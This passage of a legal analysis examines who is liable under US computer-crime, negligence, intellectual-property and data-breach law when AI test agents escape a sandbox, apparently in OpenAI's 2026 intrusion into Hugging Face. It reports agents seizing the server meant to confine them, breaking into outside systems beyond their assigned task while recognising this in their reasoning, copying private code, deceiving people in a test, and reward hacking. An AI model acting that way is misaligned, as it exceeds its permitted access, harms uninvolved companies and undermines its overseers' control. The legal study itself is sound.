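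*Morris* would apply fully to someone who told an agent to break into whatever vulnerable computers it could find. It would also prevent an operator who intended an intrusion from arguing that the damage was unexpected. Congress has since rewritten (a)(5), and (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) now separate access from damage much as the court did.

Cohen and colleagues' other example, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same weakness. A remote software update had unintentionally damaged a car's system, and a federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA. The court was deciding whether the claim could proceed, not whether Porsche was liable. Porsche had also meant to send the update to the cars that received it. The case would be useful against a company that deliberately sent an agent into a customer's system and accidentally damaged it, but OpenAI had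 not meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the question of who gains access

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The dispute concerned the AI company Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions. The browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon.

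Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome and tried to block them before suing in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending trial) against Perplexity. The judge thought Amazon probably had the right to refuse the agent access to password-protected accounts, even if the account holders had agreed to it.

At the appeal hearing in June, one of the judges asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not need to answer this. On 4 August it cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The user had accessed Amazon with the help of the Assistant, which the court described as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic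 AI Accessing Amazon*).

The court was also concerned that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to prosecution. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA has the same meaning in criminal and civil cases, so Perplexity benefited from this rule although nobody had charged it with a crime.

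The decision is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be the one gaining access. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss to sue.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as Yona reports for the legal website FindLaw. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then continued with an amended lawsuit in the district court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). In the latest ruling, on 1 December, the judge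 removed parts of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

The August decision would help OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity. Perplexity avoided liability because someone else had sent the agent and Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon. OpenAI built and ran the agents that entered Hugging Face, and it set their task. A court could therefore find that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face, using the agents as a tool. The agents' use of a Modal customer's container would probably make no difference, since human hackers also use other people's machines to hide. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

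In the Anthropic cases, a court following this reasoning would have to decide whether Anthropic or Irregular was using the tool.

Amazon also sued under California's computer-crime law, which covers people who cause a computer to be accessed as well as those who access it. The Ninth Circuit still treated the user as the relevant person. The wording about causing access fits an operator like OpenAI fairly well, but the provision Amazon relied on applies only to someone who acts knowingly.

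### Whose intention could count as the company's

A company acts through people, so federal courts usually look for an employee with the required intent. If that employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too. The employee need not be senior, which makes this rule much broader than the traditional English one. An OpenAI engineer who noticed an agent inside Hugging Face's systems and told it to continue could make the company liable. Published accounts do not identify anyone who did this.

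According to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Voss cites, this problem cannot be avoided by treating the agent itself as an employee, because models are neither people nor employees. Even for human staff, the rule has limits. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents fall between these two cases, because they pursued the goal OpenAI had set but used means it had forbidden.

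A prosecutor might instead combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together the knowledge of several bank employees. At OpenAI, one group had noticed forbidden internet access in May, and another had found agents in control of the package server in July. Together, these findings make the company look careless, but they do not include knowledge of an intrusion at Hugging Face. Combining employees' knowledge also does not create an intention that none of them had.

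Wilful blindness is another possible substitute for knowledge. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cites *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The Court expressly distinguished this from recklessness and negligence. As under English law, OpenAI's decision to restart its tests looks careless but does not amount to deliberate avoidance. An operator that turned off logging because it expected the logs to show intrusions would be in a much weaker position.

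Alston & Bird also suggests that courts might consider whether an intrusion was a sufficiently foreseeable result of vague instructions. This would make prosecutions easier, but foreseeability is normally a test for negligence. A court that accepted it in place of intention would effectively remove the word "intentionally" from the statute, contrary to the rule of lenity.

A stronger argument may become available as evidence about agents accumulates. American criminal law often treats people as intending, or at least knowingly causing, a result that they are practically certain will follow. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. Anyone who repeated that test unchanged could be almost sure that some agent would act against an outsider. The objection is that being certain about what will happen across many runs is different from being certain that a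 particular victim will be harmed. A construction company may know that a worker will probably die if it builds enough, but courts do not treat it as having knowingly killed the worker who dies. Some of the agents' actions in the test were also attempts to deceive people, which are not necessarily unauthorised access.

Federal law also punishes a person who wilfully causes someone or something else to carry out an act that would be a crime if that person did it directly. This easily covers a criminal who uses an agent to break into a system. Voss compares the agent to a dog that attacks on its owner's orders, where the owner has the criminal intent that the dog cannot form. The rule does not cover a person who causes the act without criminal intent, which is also why the comparison with *Morris* fails.

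Above the Law instead points to the models' own purpose, which was to get into Hugging Face. It cites *The Phantom Agent*, a paper by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, which argues that the law should understand intent by its function rather than by a particular inner experience. OpenAI's agents would probably meet such a test, because they planned the intrusion and recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

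But evidence that an agent acted purposefully does not explain why its purpose should count as the company's. Gervais and Nay propose attributing an agent's acts to the humans behind it. Voss finds this sensible but objects that no law yet does it. The CFAA's definition of "person" ends with "legal or other entity", but that phrase probably does not cover an AI, because everything else in the list is a human being or an organisation. The Ninth Circuit has also now described an agent as a tool. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity in the appeal, concluded from the ruling that questions about an AI's intent were irrelevant to that case.

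### Suing under the CFAA

Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a CFAA violation to sue the violator. The claimant has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Both must prove the same violation, so Hugging Face would still need to show that the access was intentional. A lawsuit could at least let it obtain OpenAI's internal messages, which might show whether any employee knew more than OpenAI has disclosed.

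A claimant must also show one of five listed kinds of harm. These include physical injury and a threat to public safety, but most companies rely on a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. "Loss" covers the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems to their earlier condition. It also includes lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service. Hugging Face's spending on recovery and forensic specialists fits this definition.

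Suppose an agent takes over a small company's public application, and the company has the following costs. The figures are invented.

| Cost | Amount | Does it count as loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigate for 60 hours at $90 an hour | $5,400 | Yes, as a cost of responding |
| Outside specialists examine the damage | $12,000 | Yes, as a damage assessment |
| Staff rebuild the system for 20 hours at $90 an hour | $1,800 | Yes, as restoration |
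| The application earns nothing for two days | $3,000 | Yes, because service was interrupted |
| The company buys a stronger security system | $8,000 | Probably not, because it improves on the earlier condition |
| A customer leaves after reading about the intrusion | $25,000 | Probably not, because the interruption did not cause it |

The company has spent or lost $55,200, of which $22,200 counts as loss, well above the $5,000 threshold. If that threshold is its only ground for suing, it can recover economic damages but nothing for distress. It might still be worth claiming for the lost customer, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004) that economic damages can include lost business. A token owner who spends four hours replacing credentials, at the same hourly rate, has lost only $360 and cannot sue alone on this ground. The statute lets the government,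 but not private claimants, add up losses from a related course of conduct affecting other computers.

A civil suit must be filed within two years of the act or of the discovery of the damage. Counting from discovery could help the organisation whose systems Claude Opus 4.6 entered in January 2026, which heard nothing from Anthropic for at least six months.

Section 1030(g) also bars CFAA claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware. Hugging Face therefore could not use it to sue JFrog over the flaws in Artifactory. A developer that supplied a model but did not run it could invoke the same bar if a court classed the model as software. Section 1030(g) does not bar negligence claims under state law.

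### The executive order and the decision to prosecute

Five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This specifically includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for later use in a crime or for another unlawful purpose.

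The order makes prosecutors more likely to examine an incident like OpenAI's, but they would still have to prove intent, which is missing in that case. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue first but cannot change what Congress requires them to prove. The word "illegally" also assumes that the conduct already breaks the law. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they say that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

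When Voss wrote about the case in late July, law enforcement had said nothing publicly since Hugging Face reported the intrusion. On 24 July, the law firm Clyde & Co wrote in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) that it was too early to say whether anyone had broken the law. The authorities' silence is weak evidence of their view, because prosecutors often do not announce decisions not to bring charges.

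The Justice Department's charging policy, revised in 2022, directs prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, meaning work done in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI could say it was studying a dangerous ability in order to control it, though the decision to restart the tests in July would weaken its claim to have avoided harm. For cases of access without authorisation, the policy also requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. On the published evidence, OpenAI's staff did not know those facts.

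Voss compares the case to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, but prosecutors declined to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. OpenAI's agents had no equivalent of a safety driver when they entered Hugging Face. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they could wait until July 2031 in case evidence emerges that someone at OpenAI knew.

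## Negligence and other civil claims

Negligence is the civil claim that best fits the intrusions of 2026 because it does not require intent. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, an alert from the law firm Foley Hoag, Zick (2026) argues that OpenAI's conduct starts to look like a failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI chose to disable its classifiers, the environment failed to contain the agents, and an uninvolved company suffered the harm.

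To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Hugging Face would have good arguments on duty and breach, but it could still lose because its harm was almost entirely financial. As far as public reports show, no organisation that the agents entered had filed a negligence claim by early December 2026, so older cases are the best guide, especially those from California, where OpenAI is based.

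### Duty and foreseeability

California law makes people and companies responsible for harm they cause through a lack of ordinary care. OpenAI's best argument against owing Hugging Face a duty is that companies do not normally have to protect strangers from intruders. Hugging Face would reply that these intruders were AI agents that OpenAI had put to work in an environment it controlled.

The House of Lords dealt with a similar dispute in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Boys from a young offenders' institution escaped from an island camp while their officers slept, and damaged a yacht as they fled. The court held that the Home Office, the ministry responsible, could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because the officers controlled the boys and could foresee that they would take a boat to get away. An American court need not follow this decision, but OpenAI's position was much like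 the officers', because it controlled the agents and had asked them to attack computers.

The same reasoning would help a claimant against AISI. Parliament allowed ordinary negligence claims against the Crown in 1947, so the presumption that probably shields AISI's department from the Computer Misuse Act would not protect it from a negligence claim.

OpenAI could not escape liability solely because the agents acted autonomously. Alston & Bird describes a recent California law that rules out this defence for companies that developed, modified or used an AI system. Such a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were at fault.

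Foreseeability would probably be the main dispute. Hugging Face would only have to show that a reasonable developer would have expected harm of this general kind, even if the agents caused it in an unusual way. Under the CFAA, by contrast, it would have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew of the intrusion.

The strongest evidence is that alerts in June and July notified OpenAI's staff that agents taking this same test had seized a server meant to confine them. OpenAI's timeline also lists an earlier episode, on 26 May, when agents doing unrelated research asked for access to two restricted benchmark datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI may have worked this out only afterwards, but a claimant could argue that it should have checked its logs sooner.

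Hugging Face could also rely on the May paper about the benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). It found that the seven models captured 206 of their 575 flags (about 36%) through a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent had found a more powerful weakness close to the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for entirely new ways in.

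This shows that agents look for another route when the assigned one seems blocked, but it all happened inside the test targets, so it is not evidence that agents attack outsiders. The paper's description of its network controls may be more damaging to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues restricted internet access partly to limit "potential reward hacking through web search", meaning that agents might look up answers online instead of doing the work. Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs.

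OpenAI would reply that looking up an answer is very different from breaking into the company that holds it. Its August report calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, and the agents got out through a flaw that even JFrog did not know about. This defence would have been strong in April, but by 7 July agents had already used one unknown flaw in the same product to take over the server, so a second was easy to imagine.

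### Breach and the problem of hindsight

American courts often judge negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose that pausing its tests for another two weeks would have cost OpenAI $300,000, and that restarting them immediately carried a 5% chance of a $10 million intrusion. The expected loss is $500,000, so a careful company would have waited. These figures are invented, and the parties in a real trial would argue at length over each one.

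OpenAI's best defence is that it took precautions that seemed sensible at the time. OpenAI reported that the controls balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat. ExploitGym also let agents install packages, so OpenAI could argue that it followed normal practice. Courts give weight to normal practice but do not always treat it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none, because a radio would have warned the crews of a storm.

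| Precaution | At OpenAI before the intrusion | At OpenAI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of code | A container for each run | Virtual machines for high-risk code |
| Internet access | Direct access blocked, but a shared package server could reach the internet | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, with two independent layers of control |
| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Mostly for internal coding agents | Expanding to all work in which models use tools |
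| Stopping a run | On-call staff saw no need to stop after the June alert | Staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false |

Hugging Face would like a jury to see the right-hand column, but American rules of evidence generally forbid using later repairs to prove earlier carelessness. One reason is that a repair reflects what the company learned from the accident. Baron Bramwell, an English judge, made a similar point in 1869 when he rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Another reason is that companies might otherwise put off repairs for fear of losing a lawsuit.

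The rule has limits that would help Hugging Face. It covers only measures taken after the harm, so a jury could hear about OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July, which came before the break-in. Those repairs show that the company was trying to be careful, but also that it knew it had a problem. If a defendant denies that a precaution was feasible, a claimant may also use later repairs to show that it was. OpenAI could hardly deny that monitoring was feasible, because it was already checking the reasoning of its internal coding agents, though it had not extended this to most research work.

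A claim against Anthropic or Irregular would be simpler on this point. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have cost almost nothing, and Anthropic has said that either company could have prevented the incidents by doing so.

### Causation and shared fault

OpenAI would argue that Hugging Face's own weaknesses caused the loss. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face said the intruder had exploited two flaws in its dataset processing. Its users had also left valid tokens publicly visible. Without the flaws, the tokens would probably have exposed only those users' accounts.

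Hugging Face has a good answer, because harm can have several causes. OpenAI's tests were dangerous because the agents were good at finding flaws in software. OpenAI could not plausibly claim to be surprised that they found some in the first large platform they attacked.

The flaws are more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat the claim. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, and the claimant's award is reduced by its own share. A claimant in California can recover something even if it was mostly to blame, whereas many other states bar a claim once the claimant's share reaches 50% or 51%. All complex software has flaws, so OpenAI would need to show that Hugging Face was careless in not finding these ones or not reacting sooner. It might point out that the intrusion took place over a weekend and that Hugging Face later improved its alerts to page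 someone within minutes on any day, though that argument also relies on hindsight.

The benchmark's creators are unlikely defendants. In Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, they had no part in deploying or running OpenAI's test.

Other victims would find causation harder to prove. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic cases, the party behind the incident held the main evidence and examined it only after an outside event. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked has a further difficulty, because other developers' models probably attacked it too. A California rule could help. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not tell which of them had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury.

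### The rule on purely economic loss

A negligence claim normally covers injury to people, damage to property and the financial losses that follow from them, but usually not financial loss alone. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), for example, contractors carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a steel factory. The factory's owner recovered £768 for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on that batch, but not the £1,767 it would have made on four more batches during the power cut.

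In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court applied the same principle to a huge leak from a gas storage site that drove thousands of people from their homes. It held that local businesses could not claim for lost trade. A major accident can cost almost everyone nearby some money, and the court saw no sensible way to decide which of them should recover.

OpenAI's best argument in the case would probably be that Hugging Face's costs are of this kind. Hugging Face's hardware still works, and the company spent money on specialists, staff time and new credentials.

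Hugging Face could answer that the agents did damage property, because it had to rebuild the machines they took over. Courts disagree about whether corrupted software counts as property damage when the computer itself is unharmed. The argument is weaker still if Hugging Face rented the machines. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), the US Supreme Court refused compensation to a company that had hired a ship and lost the use of it when a dry dock damaged the propeller, which belonged to the shipowner.

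Californian courts also make an exception where the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow work on its rented premises had cost it business, even though the landlord had hired the contractor. The contractor's work was meant to benefit the restaurant, whereas OpenAI's test was not meant to affect Hugging Face. Still, Hugging Face could fairly argue that the worry about endless claimants does not apply to it, because the agents entered its own systems. A court could reasonably extend the exception to this case, but that would go beyond the existing decisions.

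An organisation may be unable to recover the cost of responding to an intrusion if the access was unintentional. The CFAA covers that cost only when access was intentional, and a negligence claim, which doesn't require intention, may exclude it.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

The law makes whoever carries on certain activities pay for the resulting harm, however careful they were. The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes does so at their own risk. English courts now limit the rule to harm to land, although its wording closely fits a hacking agent kept in a sandbox.

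American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the latest edition of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, the activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Cyber evaluations of powerful models are still uncommon, and Cotra's view that containment alone is a losing battle supports the argument that they remain risky even with reasonable care. But a strict liability claim over copied datasets would probably fail, because copying data is not physical harm. The Anthropic cases fit the rule even less well, because an ordinary check would have prevented them.

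Houston law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for a modest harm if the developer had risked a catastrophe too large to insure or pay for. Another legal scholar, Anat Lior, compares the user of an AI system to an employer, who is liable for employees' wrongs even without being personally at fault.

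The July intrusion is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as a "warning shot", and the damage was small compared with what agents holding those credentials could have done. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Zick quotes, called it "a classic externality", meaning that a company's test imposed costs on people outside it. Strict liability would make the company bear those costs. It might also discourage testing, although Weil's proposal would reduce this effect by making developers equally liable for harm from models they release untested. Courts would have to change the law to adopt the proposal. California currently allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

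### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. Lawyers revived it in the 1990s for unwanted traffic on computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. California's Supreme Court found no trespass, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their operation. Hugging Face could meet this test, since it had to rebuild machines. A company would struggle to meet it if an agent had only read its records.

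The defendant must also have meant to interfere with the property, though an honest mistake about who owned it is no defence. A human tester who attacked a real company's server, believing it was part of the exercise, could therefore be liable. But the staff who launched the 2026 tests never chose real companies' servers as targets. American law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, as when someone throws a stone at one person and hits a bystander. This requires the original aim to be wrongful, and OpenAI was entitled to have its own test machines attacked.

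### Claims over copied code and data

*OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) reports that the copying of private code from Hugging Face has raised new questions about whether developers are liable under intellectual-property law for what agents do.

The federal trade-secret statute protects information that has economic value because it is secret, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Private repositories on a protected network probably qualify if the code is valuable enough. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. This is easier to prove than intention, but OpenAI apparently did not know about the copied files until 20 July. From that date it had every reason to know that they had been improperly obtained, so using them afterwards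 would be much riskier legally than having received them. The platform user who owned the private CyberGym file would have a separate claim from Hugging Face's.

A defendant can directly infringe copyright without a guilty state of mind, but must have caused the copying. Courts have often excused companies whose systems copied something automatically at a customer's command, reasoning that the customer made the copy. No customer was involved in July, so OpenAI is the obvious candidate for having made the copy. A successful claim might still bring the owner little money. If the work was unpublished and the owner had not registered the copyright before the copying, the owner cannot claim the fixed sums available under American law and would have to prove an actual loss or a profit by OpenAI.

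### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly treats software as a product. It applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the software in these incidents.

Hugging Face could not have used the directive anyway, because only human beings can claim compensation under it. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might therefore have a claim, but a company with a ruined server would not. The directive also does not cover private data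 that an agent only copied.

For those who qualify, the directive removes some of the obstacles in a negligence case. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else exploited the flaw. A research prototype that a developer uses only in its American laboratory would probably fall outside the directive. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most claims by businesses to national law.

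### Dividing a loss between four parties

Suppose an outside evaluation company tests a developer's model, and the model escapes through a flaw in a vendor's package server and breaks into a platform. The platform loses $10 million. A jury assigns 35% of the fault to the developer for removing safeguards and writing a vague prompt, 30% to the evaluator for not monitoring the test, and 15% to the vendor and 20% to the platform for flaws in their own systems. These figures are invented.

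| Party | By fault alone | If the evaluator has promised to cover the developer up to $2m | If the evaluator has also promised to cover the vendor above $0.2m | If the economic-loss rule bars the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Evaluation partner | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Tool vendor | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Platform | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The indemnities in the table, which are promises to cover someone else's liability, move most of the bill to the evaluator, even though the jury blamed the developer more. The platform never agreed to them, so they do not bind it. Under California's rules for financial losses, the platform could collect its whole $8 million from any one defendant, probably the richest, and that company would have to recover the rest from the others. An indemnity also protects a company only as far as its giver can pay. If the evaluator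 has only $4 million, the developer and the vendor must cover the remaining $2.3 million.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published the terms of their agreement. Zick recommends that contracts for AI systems set containment requirements and state who pays if a vendor's AI escapes. Lowenstein Sandler says companies should ask their suppliers to notify them of incidents that start in someone else's test environment.

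A platform might also have a contract with the developer. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and many platforms' terms forbid users from attacking the service. A claim for breach of those terms would largely avoid the economic-loss rule, because contract law routinely compensates financial loss. Hugging Face would still have to show that the terms covered agents using other people's accounts.

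### What insurance covers

Cyber insurance usually pays for the policyholder's own costs after an intrusion, such as investigation, restoration and lost income, and for third-party claims against the policyholder. A victim like Hugging Face would mainly need cover for its own costs, and an operator like OpenAI for claims. Ordinary business liability policies are less useful because they commonly exclude the loss of electronic data. Since January 2026, American insurers have also had a standard generative AI exclusion that they can add to such policies.

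Zick notes that insurers wrote cyber policies with human attackers in mind, so companies should check whether their policy excludes or limits losses from AI-driven incidents, and whether it pays when their own AI breaches someone else's systems. Zick expects higher premiums or narrower cover for companies that run agents without good containment. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

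Insurance can also lead to a lawsuit that the victim does not want. An insurer that pays a claim usually acquires the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. If Hugging Face's insurer paid for the clean-up, it could sue OpenAI even if the two companies were on good terms.

### Why the victims have mostly cooperated

OpenAI presented the response to the incident as a joint effort from the start, saying in the title of its first statement that the two companies "partner to address security incident". Delangue said that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he demanded the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing power. No public account shows whether OpenAI agreed. The computing power would be worth a great deal to a company like Hugging Face, and a claimant would otherwise have to sue to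 obtain the records.

None of the victims has fully explained why it has not sued, but there are some likely reasons. The economic-loss rule makes the result uncertain, and a trial would expose Hugging Face's own security to hostile questioning. NVIDIA, which agreed in September to buy the company, sells chips to OpenAI and would have little to gain from a lawsuit. Most token owners lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The organisations that Claude entered have mostly stayed anonymous, and suing could reveal that they had missed an intrusion. They also have time to decide, since California generally allows three years to bring claims over damage to property.

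### The lawsuits that do exist

The best-known lawsuit to cite the intrusions comes from four nonprofits: Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued in San Francisco on 12 November, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. They want a court order stopping the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their current best models.

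The complaint uses the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that developers cannot control their systems, according to Athrappully. It does not seek compensation for the damage the intrusion caused. The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies have violated public policies, including the protection of computer systems from unauthorised access. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. The complaint also cites California's law against blaming an autonomous AI.

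The unfair competition law requires private claimants to have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The companies will probably challenge this claim first, because the agents did not enter the nonprofits' systems. The law also does not provide for damages, so a victory would bring Hugging Face no compensation. It could still help later claimants show that the harm was foreseeable. The complaint alleges that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

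Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more states did so in October, but Hindustan Times describes these cases as mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users. Alabama's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face intrusion and subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Axios reports that other states have asked the company to preserve documents. If those documents become public, they could show what OpenAI's managers knew when they restarted the tests, which is the evidence a negligence claimant would most need.

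## Laws that require notice of a data breach

Breach-notification laws generally require whoever holds the data to report a breach. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face may therefore have had to notify regulators and the people whose data the agents reached, while OpenAI, whose agents broke in, may not have had to notify anyone. Zick writes that it is "not yet clear" whether a company must give notice when its AI causes a breach somewhere else. Under most current laws it probably need not. But if an agent copies data, its operator then holds the copy and can acquire duties of its own.

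### Who must report under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Britain kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, but it has an office in Paris and users all over Europe, so the GDPR probably covers much of the personal data it holds.

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach to include accidents as well as unlawful acts. As the law firm HSF Kramer points out in *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), this definition has never required a human attacker, so a platform must report an intrusion by an AI agent on the same terms as one by a criminal.

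The definition does not specify whose security has to fail. OpenAI's sandbox also failed, which led to the access at Hugging Face, so a regulator could try to argue that OpenAI had suffered a personal data breach. But Article 33 puts the duty to notify on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. OpenAI had made no such decisions about Hugging Face's records before its agents reached them.

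A processor is an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. A hub is usually the controller of its own account records, but the processor of personal data in a private dataset that a business customer uploaded. If an intruder copies the dataset, the hub must tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer then decides whether it has to notify anyone else.

A controller has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify its regulator, where feasible, and can supply the details in stages. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before reaching that point.

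The duty also depends on the risk to people. If harm is unlikely, for instance because the intruder took only encrypted files without the key, the controller just has to record the breach internally. Otherwise it must notify the regulator. If the risk is high, as with stolen medical records, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected as well, unless it has since removed the danger. It can make a public announcement instead if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

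The breached organisation is also responsible for its own security, whoever attacked it. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the French regulator fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million in January after a breach affecting 24 million subscribers. Regulators can also penalise late notice, though sometimes mildly. Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026) describes a case in which the Berlin regulator reprimanded an organisation for reporting late but did not fine it.

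EU governments want to relax these rules and agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that controllers would have 96 hours to notify the regulator, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. Talks with the European Parliament cannot start until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the 72-hour rule still applies. The change would give a hub an extra day to investigate. The hub would also have to judge whether the risk was high enough to report, which is hard when nobody knows who the intruder is.

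### California's narrower definition

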